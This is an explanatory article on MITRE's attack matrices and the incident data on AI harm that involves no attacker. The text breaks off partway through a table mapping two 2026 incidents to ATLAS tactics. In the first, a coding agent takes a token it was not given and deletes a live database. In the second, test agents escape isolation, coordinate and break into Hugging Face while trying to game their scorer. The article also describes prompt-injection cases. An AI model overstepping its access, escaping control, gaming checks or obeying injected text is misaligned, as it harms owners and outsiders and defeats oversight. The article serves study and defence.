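# What attacker-centred security frameworks miss about unintentional AI failures

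## What are attack matrices, and what is a failure with no attacker?

An attack matrix is a table of what attackers do to computer systems. Each column is a goal an attacker may have during an attack, such as getting into a network, staying there unnoticed or stealing data, and the entries below it are known methods of reaching that goal. Security teams use these tables to plan tests, sort reports about intruders and find holes in their own defences. The best known is ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit, has published since 2015. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a similar table for artificial intelligence, which covers attacks on machine-learning models, chatbots and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending email, and acts on the results.

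AI systems also cause harm in ordinary use, when nobody intends it and nobody supplies a malicious input. Such harm is a failure with no attacker. For example, a coding agent might delete a company's live database while fixing a bug. The damage may be as great as any a saboteur could do, yet the employee who set the task only wanted the bug fixed. The history of attack tables helps explain whether a team that plans its defence with one would foresee such an event.

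### From the kill chain to ATLAS

The starting point was *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. It described well-funded intruders who returned year after year, often through software flaws that had no patch yet. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin considered existing defences inadequate against such groups, because antivirus programs and patching deal with known weaknesses and incident response begins only after a break-in has succeeded. They took the term "kill chain" from American military targeting doctrine and described an intrusion as seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing malicious code into, say, a PDF), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives.

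An intruder has to complete all seven phases, so blocking any one of them stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues drew a grid of the phases against six things a defender can do (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy) and filled it with tools. At the exploitation phase, a patch denies the attack and monitoring software on the machine detects it. An empty cell may show where to spend money. They illustrated the method with three attempts by one group. In December the defenders blocked a delivery and discovered a new exploit inside it. In March the intruders changed their packaging and delivery, which got them past the earlier detection, but they reused the exploit, and the attempt still failed. The method works because opponents have plans and habits. An agent that deletes a database by mistake has neither, and it reaches the seventh phase without passing through the other six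 because its owner has already given it access.

The kill chain's seven phases are too coarse for daily work. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that such models describe an attacker's general course but not the individual actions, how one leads to another, or which records would reveal them. From 2010, MITRE ran exercises on a heavily monitored part of its own network, where one team imitated known intruders and another hunted for them. Both teams needed a common list of intruder behaviour, so MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By April 2026 the main matrix had 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists techniques that involve AI among the additions of October 2026. The list grew as attackers changed. Its early tactics dealt mostly with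 the theft of information, and MITRE added a tactic for damage, called Impact, only in 2019, when ransomware and disk-wiping had become hard to leave out.

Machine learning then brought new kinds of attack, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or altering an image so that a model misreads it. Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems; security analysts in particular tended to think of the danger as futuristic. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 organisations, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They kept the layout of ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Microsoft named security analysts as the primary audience, explaining, "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec problem." The same announcement already pointed engineers and policymakers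 to a separate taxonomy of the ways machine learning fails.

MITRE continued the project as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). MITRE (2023) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. It has grown quickly since agents came into use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. The July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics and 37 mitigations, and its case studies are numbered past 50. Eight of the eleven mitigations added after September 2025 concern agents.

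### How to read a matrix

A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, and a technique is how the attacker carries it out. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a measure that stops a technique from working, and a case study is a record of a real incident or an exercise by researchers. The 16 tactics in ATLAS are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, AI model access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, AI attack staging, command and control, exfiltration and impact. All but AI model access and AI attack staging, which are specific to machine learning, have a counterpart in ATT&CK.

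Suppose, for example, that an attacker wants to read other companies' email. An early goal would be what MITRE calls Resource Development, in which the adversary is "trying to establish resources they can use to support operations". One technique for this goal is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which has a sub-technique called AI Agent Tools. Tools are small programs that give agents many of their abilities, such as sending email or searching a database, and strangers often write and publish them. The attacker publishes a tool with malicious instructions or hidden behaviour and waits for somebody's agent to install it. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. This one is graded "Realized", which is above the lowest grade, "Feasible", meaning that a technique has worked in a research setting.

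In one case study of such an attack, somebody registered the name `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of software packages, posing as the email company Postmark. The first versions of the tool were harmless. Once it had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the impostor released a new version that blind-copied the impostor on every email users sent through it.

At least three of the 37 mitigations are relevant to this case. Verify AI Artifacts means checking a file's cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from its contents, to make sure no attacker has altered it. The package would have passed this check, because the thief published it. Code Signing, which blocks software without a trusted digital signature, would have helped only a company that refused anything Postmark itself had not signed. An AI Bill of Materials, a full list of the components in a system, would not have prevented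 the theft, but a company could have used it to find out quickly whether it was running the package.

ATLAS and ATT&CK both classify actions by the attacker's purpose. All 16 tactic descriptions in ATLAS begin with the words "The adversary is". In ATT&CK, the same act can fall under different tactics. Strom and colleagues explain that deleting files belongs under Defense Evasion if the intruder wants to avoid detection, and under Impact if the intruder wants to destroy the files. An agent that deletes files by mistake has neither purpose, so an analyst has no basis for choosing a tactic.

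ATLAS does include the destruction of data by agents. In one exercise, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF. Anthropic's Claude, which was operating a computer for a user, read them and ran a command to delete the whole file system. In July 2025 somebody slipped a prompt into Amazon's coding assistant instructing it to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the altered version, and only a syntax error kept the code from running. The database owner in the opening example suffered a similar kind of loss, but MITRE records an actor, as well as a target, for every case in the catalogue.

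The mitigations are less closely tied to attackers than the tactics are. Several apply least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, so that it can do little damage whatever the cause. Another covers training agents to keep their actions within their task. Even so, MITRE frames its advice around adversaries. It recommends watching a model for drift, a gradual change in the data or in what the data mean, because drift "may indicate data tampering and poisoning". The entry does not mention that drift also happens when customers change their habits.

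### Threats, hazards and losses

Safety engineers, who have analysed systems such as aircraft and industrial plant for decades, start from different terms. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) complained that people in AI borrow terms from both fields and use them interchangeably. The table applies the main terms to the coding agent and the database.

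| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A potential event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | A thief steals the agent's password and wipes the database |
| Hazard | A condition of the system that can lead to harm, whatever brings it about | The agent has permission to delete live data, and there is no separate backup |
| Loss | An outcome that the people responsible for a system have decided must not happen | Customers' records are gone for good |
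| Error | A wrong state of the system, or a human action that produces a wrong result | The agent takes the live database for a test copy |
| Failure | The system can no longer perform a required function, or not within its specified limits | The company's shop stops taking orders |

The hazard exists before anyone acts, and it is the same hazard for the thief and for the bug fix. Khlaaf accordingly allows that a threat can count as a kind of hazard. The definition of a threat also doesn't require an attacker. Accidental deletion damages the availability of data just as malicious deletion does, so a security team could include accidents in its list of threats under its own definition. The matrix leaves them out because every tactic in it involves an adversary.

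The phrase "failure with no attacker" covers more than what engineers call a "failure". Khlaaf argues that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. For example, an agent told to cut storage costs may delete old records that a court later wants to see, even though every part of the agent worked as designed. This counts as a failure with no attacker because the harm came from ordinary use and nobody intended it.

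Khlaaf defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings, and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system. Khlaaf concludes that threat modelling, the practice of working out how an adversary could harm a system, is poorly suited to finding hazards and should normally be part of a larger safety analysis. Khlaaf argues from definitions and doesn't test one method against the other, but the definitions are established and the argument is somewhat persuasive.

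Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent instead. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If line noise may garble it, she adds a checksum, which Bob recomputes to check for changes. If an enemy may tamper with it, a checksum is useless, because the enemy can alter the message and compute a new one. Alice then needs an authentication code, which nobody can produce without a secret key. The paper does not take the example further, but an authentication code would also catch line noise. It would not help if Alice had typed the wrong amount in the message. A defence against attackers may therefore cover some accidents and miss others.

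The direction of harm and the intent behind it usually put an incident in the same category, but not always. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters, the harm flows outward from the system, so Khlaaf would call it a safety problem, while Lin and colleagues would call it a security problem because of the fraudster's intent. The reverse happens when a power cut corrupts a model's files, because the harm flows inward but nobody intended it. The coding agent is hard to classify because the answer depends on what "the system" means. If it means the agent, the database is part of the surroundings and the deletion is plainly a safety problem. If it means the company's whole network, the agent has damaged the availability of the system it belongs to, which sounds like the security team's job. The safety and security teams could therefore each reasonably assume that the other is handling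 it.

### Four kinds of harm

Incidents involving AI can be separated into four kinds, according to who intended what. The examples are invented.

- An attack on an AI system: a thief hides instructions in an invoice, and the accounts agent that reads it pays the thief. Security specialists call this method prompt injection.
- Misuse of an AI system: a swindler has a chatbot write letters in the style of a bank. The chatbot works properly and is the tool, not the target.
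- A failure with no attacker: a pharmacy's assistant misreads a decimal point and prints a label with ten times the right dose.
- Agent overreach: an agent with orders to book a venue within a budget finds the file that holds the limit and raises it. It pursues its task by leaving the scope it was given, and no person directed it to do so.

Real events do not always fall clearly into one of these categories. Suppose two employees each tell an agent to "delete every message older than a year". One needs the space and has forgotten that the law requires the company to keep the messages. The other has heard about an audit and wants to destroy the evidence. The agent runs the same commands under the same permissions, and the logs and the loss are identical. The first case is a failure with no attacker and the second is misuse, but they differ only in the employee's intent, which no log records.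 Requiring a second approval before any mass deletion might well have stopped both.

An attack can also have an accidental equivalent. Prompt injection works because a language model may treat text it reads as a command. A software manual that advises its human readers to "delete the data folder and start again" could have the same effect on an agent that consults it, although its writer meant no harm. The line between overreach and simple failure can also be unclear. The coding agent simply failed if it mistook the live database for a test copy, but it overreached if it was told to leave the live database alone and went in because that was quicker. Instructions are often too vague to show which of these happened. And if an agent finds a password and uses it to enter a supplier's server to finish its work, the supplier will see an intrusion that includes several techniques from the matrix,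 even though no person chose to intrude.

Strom and colleagues recognise that ordinary and hostile behaviour can look alike. They give the example of `ipconfig`, a command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network, and technicians run it to diagnose a faulty connection, so an alert every time would be excessive. The same is true of the use of valid accounts. Someone hunting for intruders has to distinguish attacks from this legitimate activity. A failure with no attacker occurs within the legitimate activity, under a valid account and during work that somebody asked for.

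Attacker-centred frameworks are therefore open to the criticism that they can miss hazards no attacker would bother with. A team working through ATLAS considers whether an adversary could use each technique on its system. The team will notice the agent's standing permission to delete live data if one of those techniques leads to it, but nothing in the process prompts them to consider what the agent might do with an ordinary request.

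An attack matrix doesn't prompt a team to consider accidents, but the team may still think of backups, and permissions it tightened against thieves may also limit what a mistaken agent can do. How much the missing prompt matters depends on how much AI harm involves no attacker, and on whether alternatives, chiefly hazard analyses from safety engineering, would find what the matrix leaves out. The omission doesn't mean MITRE failed at what it set out to do. It built ATLAS to catalogue attacks, and places the catalogue within a "broader AI assurance landscape". Strom and colleagues likewise warn that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that nobody should aim to cover all of it. If accidents are overlooked, the fault lies with a security programme that treats the matrix as a complete account of what can go wrong.

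## How much of the harm from AI involves no attacker?

Nobody has directly measured how much of the harm from AI involves no attacker. The available figures come from catalogues of public reports, in which the share of harm with no attacker ranges from about a quarter to 86%. The figures differ mostly because the compilers had different rules about what to include. The highest covers agents working for legitimate owners, and the lowest covers six months in which most reports in a general database involved misuse. Attacks on AI systems themselves, the subject of ATLAS, seem to make up less than a tenth of the two broadest catalogues.

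### Agents working for their owners

The catalogue in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) has the highest share of incidents with no attacker. It covers incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent took an action through a tool, and that action did harm or achieved an attacker's goal. AI agents searched for these incidents and found 253. Other agents checked each report against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account of the failure. They confirmed 244, 76 of them only after correcting a detail. Two reports contradicted their sources. In one, the headline said an agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

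To qualify, an incident also had to follow from an action the agent chose. Wang and colleagues excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. They divided the remaining 199 incidents by type of evidence: 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products on sale, 28 came from vendors' evaluations of their own systems, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

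Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 (86%) had no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. By contrast, 88 of the 89 demonstrations involved an adversary, and 76 were prompt injections, so a team that learned about agents from published demonstrations would see almost nothing but attacks. This difference is probably unsurprising, because security researchers look for ways to attack a product and publish what they find, whereas an accident becomes public only after it has happened to somebody.

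Each incident has one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision.

| Root cause | Why the agent's action did harm | Incidents (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | It followed text from a web page, email or other outside source | 82 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a drastic step for which a human process would require a confirmation or a limit | 27 |
| Goal overreach | It left its scope to reach its goal | 27 |
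| Wrong target | It acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 |
| Untrusted component | It used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 |
| Fabrication | It stated something false and somebody relied on it | 6 |
| Failure escalation | Its attempt to recover from an error made things worse | 2 |
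| Manipulation | A person or another agent talked it into the action | 1 |

Wrong target and unchecked authority account for 52 of the 199 incidents, but 44 of the 72 in the wild. Goal overreach accounts for another 10 of the 72 and instruction disregard for 7. The most common damage was lost data, in 32 cases. Goal overreach, also called agent overreach, is not a no-attacker failure in the strict sense. If all 10 overreach cases are among the 62 incidents counted as having no attacker, 52 strict failures remain, or 72% of the incidents in the wild.

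Two language models from different companies labelled each incident independently, and a third model settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Wang and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 and was highest for the type of adversary, if any. One author then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final labels for adversary and root cause in all of them.

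A further check went less well. The model that had settled the disagreements relabelled the 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the earlier labels, and its labels matched the earlier ones on whether there was an attacker for 66 of the incidents. The share with no attacker would fall to 56 of 72, or 78%, if the other six were all attacks that the first labels had missed, and would rise to 94% if all six had been wrongly labelled as attacks. Labelling mistakes of this size would not change the conclusion for this catalogue.

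The catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less over the same periods, from 50 to 59. These counts cover all 199 incidents, including tests. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 caused harm outside testing, and nearly all the others come from vendors' own evaluations. Part of the increase may therefore be only because vendors have begun to publish more about what their agents do in testing.

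### Why a second catalogue gives about half that share

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It counts harm as "realised" only if a real party suffered a real consequence, which leaves 184 events. Of these, 87 (47%) were what it calls safety failures, events that no adversary triggered. Another 92 came from attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and the remaining 5 began as research or as the disclosure of a flaw and ended up affecting outsiders.

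The two catalogues are consistent on demonstrations but differ on harm, and the registry's counts help explain the difference. Disclosed flaws and research demonstrations make up 285 of the registry's 487 records, and only 5 of those 285 involved realised harm.

| Events with realised harm in the registry | Total | No adversary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 184 | 87 | 47% |
| The AI system itself acted | 124 | 77 | 62% |
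| The AI system acted and was generative | 81 | 34 | 42% |

Kumar and colleagues include events in which the AI system was only a target, such as theft of its data, and events in which a person acted on its output. Of the 60 such events that did harm, only 10 were safety failures. Wang and colleagues would have excluded all 60 because no agent chose the harmful action. Without them, the share of harmful events in the registry that were safety failures rises to 62%.

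The registry also has 44 records of physical machines that run without generative AI. Of these, 43 involve realised harm, and by subtraction all 43 are safety failures. Wang and colleagues studied only agents based on language models, so the comparison has to exclude these machines too, which lowers the share to 42%. The two differences in scope roughly cancel out. On the most comparable set of events, the shares are 42% and 86%, a slightly wider gap than before.

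Wang and colleagues' exclusions most likely explain the rest. They left out agents with malicious owners, whereas Kumar and colleagues include agents that adversaries operate. They also counted the ten campaigns from threat reports separately from harm in the wild. Adding those ten campaigns back would give 62 of 82, or 76%. Another 45 verified incidents failed their entry rules for various reasons. On the extreme assumption that all 45 were attacks that did harm, the share would be 62 of 127, or 49%, close to the registry's figure.

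The percentages therefore cover different sets of events. Of the cases where an agent doing legitimate work caused damage, 86% had no attacker. Of all events in which an agent played some part, including those where a criminal was running the agent, 47% had no attacker. A company that wants to know what its own agent may do should give more weight to the 86%.

The results also depend on where the compilers looked. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories and threat intelligence, which exist to record attacks. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Their catalogue also begins three years earlier than the other one, whose accidents are mostly from 2026.

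Its labels are harder to assess. One person made or decided the initial labels, and a second checked all 487 records while able to see those labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues mark the AI system's causal role as debatable in 113 records. The 62% and 42% figures depend on that label, but the 47% figure doesn't.

A third catalogue is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it holds 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR chose the incidents because the agents misbehaved, so the catalogue can't show what share of AI harm in general involves no attacker.

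### What "intentional" means in the wider databases

Most recorded harm from AI involves no attacker. The best-known general collection of incidents is the AI Incident Database. A non-profit gathers public reports, mainly journalism, and groups them into incidents. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *How is AI harming us?*, a page from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a later count of 1,600 incidents.

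The database publishes labels for 988 of its incidents under a taxonomy from MIT. Of these, 560 (57%) are unintentional, 416 (42%) are intentional and 12 are neither. MIT more recently analysed the full database and put the intentional share at about half. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is now generating deepfake videos. The intentional share has apparently grown as these videos have spread, although changes in the labelling may explain some of the difference.

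In this taxonomy, an incident is intentional if the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. That includes a swindler who uses a cloned voice and a company that builds a biased system on purpose, although neither is attacking an AI system. These figures therefore don't show that attackers cause about half of all harm from AI.

Of the 988 incidents, 283 are labelled under the risk type "malicious actors and misuse". These include 193 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 84 of disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns, and six of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Attacks on AI systems belong to a different group, privacy and security, which has 76 incidents and includes accidental leaks of personal data. Even if all 76 were attacks, they would make up 8% of the total and 18% of the incidents labelled intentional.

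This ceiling has a weakness, because an attack can be the first step in misuse. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that attacks in the database's harmful incidents are often jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Somebody who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam letters has both attacked and misused it, but a label for the main type of risk may record only the scam. The study also found that most attacks in the database took place in experiments and led to no real-world harm, which matches the two catalogues of agent incidents.

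Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by how the harm came about. The largest group, 89 incidents, was AI failure, which includes errors, malfunctions and bias. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built one for a harmful purpose. Hoffmann classed most incidents as unintentional, partly because that was the default when intent was unclear. Many cases lie between accident and intent, for example when a developer is negligent or ignores harm that was easy to foresee.

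Some unintentional harm comes from AI systems that work as intended. Hoffmann's example is scheduling software at Starbucks, which matched staffing to predicted customer demand but left workers with unstable hours and pay.

The MIT labels also come from a language model, and the published evidence for their accuracy is limited. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified 10 incidents, and researchers compared eight models' labels with the answers the experts agreed on. On the causal labels, which include intent, every model agreed with those answers more often than the experts agreed with each other. Ten incidents are too few to show how often the pipeline mislabels intent in unusual cases, and MIT calls the patterns in the data indicative.

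The choice of categories and sources can greatly affect the results. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classified 133 incidents reported to the same database between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply-chain attacks for 7 (5%). Under MIT's labels, malicious actors and misuse make up only 29% of the 988 incidents. The recent surge in generated fakes probably explains part of the difference, as does Huwyler's broad definition of misuse. It includes prompt injection and jailbreaking alongside deepfakes and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, so attacks on AI systems cannot be separated from other misuse.

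I would not lean heavily on the 61%.

Huwyler worked alone and reports no check on the labels. The paper is also inconsistent about which failures are most common: unreliable outputs and biases in the methods section, but misuse, by a wide margin, in the results.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. It started from hundreds of millions of news items, mostly in English and Chinese. Language models picked out 264,776 reports of specific events, and another program grouped these into 54,386 incidents. Under a version of the same MIT taxonomy, the most common type was lack of capability or robustness, at 20%. The category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm came next at 18%, followed by fraud at 12% and false or misleading information at 11%. Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems made up 9%.

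The second figure is remarkable because only six of the 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database fall into the same category. News about autonomous weapons may partly explain the difference, since the category includes their use. About two-thirds of the event reports came from one commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, so that supplier's choices strongly affect the figures.

RiskNet's labels and incident count are also rough. Experts agreed well on a benchmark of 2,285 incidents (kappa 0.74), but the model that labelled the full collection identified intent correctly only 78% of the time on the test portion. In another test, the grouping program produced 476 clusters from 351 real incidents. If it split incidents at that rate throughout, the true number of incidents would be nearer 40,000.

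### How much falls within an attack matrix's scope?

The table gives each source's upper bound for attacks on AI systems. These bounds exclude accidents and misuse in which the AI system is only a tool.

| Source | Cases | No attacker, or unintentional | Attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 72 agent incidents with harm in the wild | 86% | At most 14% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 184 agent events with realised harm | 47% | At most 53%, including misuse |
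| AI Incident Database | 988 incidents | 57% | At most 8%, apart from jailbreaks filed as misuse |
| Huwyler | 133 incidents from 2025 | At least 27% | Between 5% and 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 incidents in the news | – | About 9%, including flaws nobody exploited |

For AI in general, a matrix such as ATLAS seems to cover roughly a tenth of recorded incidents or less. The rest involve either unintentional harm or misuse, and misuse makes up a growing share of these. For example, cloned voices used in calls to a bank's customers are a serious AI problem for the bank, but a catalogue of attacks on its own models will not help much with it.

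For agents the range is wider, from 14% to about half. Attacks matter more for agents because they are exposed to prompt injection and malicious tools. Even by the figure most favourable to the matrix, 47% of the events with realised harm fall outside it.

### Why none of these figures is a failure rate

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks agents carried out, and none of the catalogues has one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use does harm. If use doubled and journalists became twice as likely to report each failure, the count would quadruple even if the systems were just as safe.

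Suppose that agents carry out ten million ordinary tasks in a month and ten of them end in harm. In the same month, attackers make a thousand attempts and five succeed. In a perfect catalogue of these incidents, two-thirds would involve no attacker. Yet only one in a million ordinary tasks would cause harm, compared with one in two hundred attempted attacks. A company that faces many attacks would be wrong to conclude from the two-thirds figure that accidents are its bigger risk.

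Effective defences may also partly explain a low count of successful attacks. Kumar and colleagues point out that people seldom report controls that work. If security teams have blocked most prompt injections, the remaining harm will be mostly accidental, but relaxing the defences for that reason would be a mistake.

Lost data is the most common harm among the 72 incidents in the wild. This could be because accidents are more common than attacks, or because they are easier to notice. The owner of a deleted database finds out at once, but a company whose agent has copied its email to a thief may never know. The catalogues don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

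Accidents go unrecorded too, and most of those involving AI coding tools evidently never reach the news. In a study cited by Wang and colleagues, Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 issues that users had filed about these tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 547 operational safety failures. Wang and colleagues' own catalogue has 67 incidents with coding agents, including attacks.

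General databases are biased in their own way. Mengesha and colleagues note that collections based on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that is slow or widely spread. Hoffmann expects them to contain too many cases of misuse, which has attracted much public debate, and too few cases of harm from systems that work as designed but are used in the wrong setting.

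What counts as one incident also varies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development requires actual harm. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and the choice can greatly change the count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching incidents for 2025. They estimated that between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations lay behind those 12.

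Trends are safer to interpret than totals if the biases stay the same from one period to the next. That assumption is doubtful for the rise in agent accidents from 13 to 77, because both the use of agents and the attention they receive may have changed over those months. Determining whether agents have become more dangerous per task would require knowing how many tasks they perform and with what permissions. Mengesha and colleagues found that, for most kinds of harm from AI, such data either do not exist or are not public.

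## What happens when a failure with no attacker is put through an attack matrix?

Incident counts can measure how much harm falls outside an attack matrix, but finding out what a security team would learn from the matrix requires applying it to particular incidents. Two incidents from 2026 have public accounts detailed enough for this. In one, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The deletion leaves most columns of the ATLAS matrix empty. The intrusion has entries in nearly all of them, but the matrix has no place for the cause that investigators found.

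### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across a credential that did not match. It decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command. The volume held the live database. Nine seconds later the data was gone, along with every recent backup PocketOS could see.

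Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

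Crane published this account before Railway had recovered anything, and he was angry with both Railway and Cursor. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts but adds that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site and used them to recover all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed the recovery, which took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Crane's data was not permanently lost, as he had feared, but the Saturday was, and by his account Railway spent more than 30 hours unable to tell him whether recovery was possible.

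The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane complains that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a customer can restrict a project token to one environment. He concedes that Railway's screens did not make the right choice obvious. A project token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but all three kinds of token limit where the holder can act, so none would have let Crane permit only domain changes.

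When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of the cause, because agents misreport their own actions, which is why Wang and colleagues used code to judge the outcome of their tests. The explanation is consistent with the other facts of the incident, though. If it is right, the incident combines agent overreach with an ordinary mistake: the agent left its task to look for a token and delete the volume, and it was wrong about what the deletion would affect.

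### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion into part of the company's production systems. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and had moved through internal server clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole operation, and called the system the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. The company reported the incident to law enforcement but did not yet know whose agents they were.

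The agents belonged to OpenAI, which explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck bypassed the controls that isolated them, exchanged messages and looked for help on outside systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed".

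METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on why the agents acted as they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board, and to about 1,300 transcripts. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, which required exploiting a flaw that nobody could have exploited. They looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

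Most of the agents already had the answer to their task through a shortcut, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into another company gained the agents nothing, even towards their own goal.

This account of the cause is fairly well supported. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, confirms in a summary of the same investigation that the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also emphasizes the unsolved tasks and the scorer in its explanation, but it drew partly on METR's work, so its explanation is not fully independent. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these agents were often unreliable. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI's own report is the main source on them.

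### Both incidents, column by column

The mapping below is this reference's own, and MITRE has not endorsed it. It uses the 16 tactic descriptions in the July 2026 version of ATLAS. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a research centre within MITRE, reports that ATLAS is now released monthly, so later versions may differ in detail.

MITRE's descriptions all concern an adversary, and neither incident had one, so applying them literally would leave the whole table blank. The table therefore uses the descriptions with "the agent" in place of "the adversary". A dash means that nothing in the incident fits the description even with that change.

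| Tactic | PocketOS deletion | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | – | The agents studied public material about the test and searched outside services for answers |
| Resource development | – | They set up a message board and collected other people's credentials |
| Initial access | – (PocketOS had already let the agent in) | They entered Hugging Face through a malicious dataset |
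| AI model access | – | – |
| Execution | – (the command was an ordinary one) | They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
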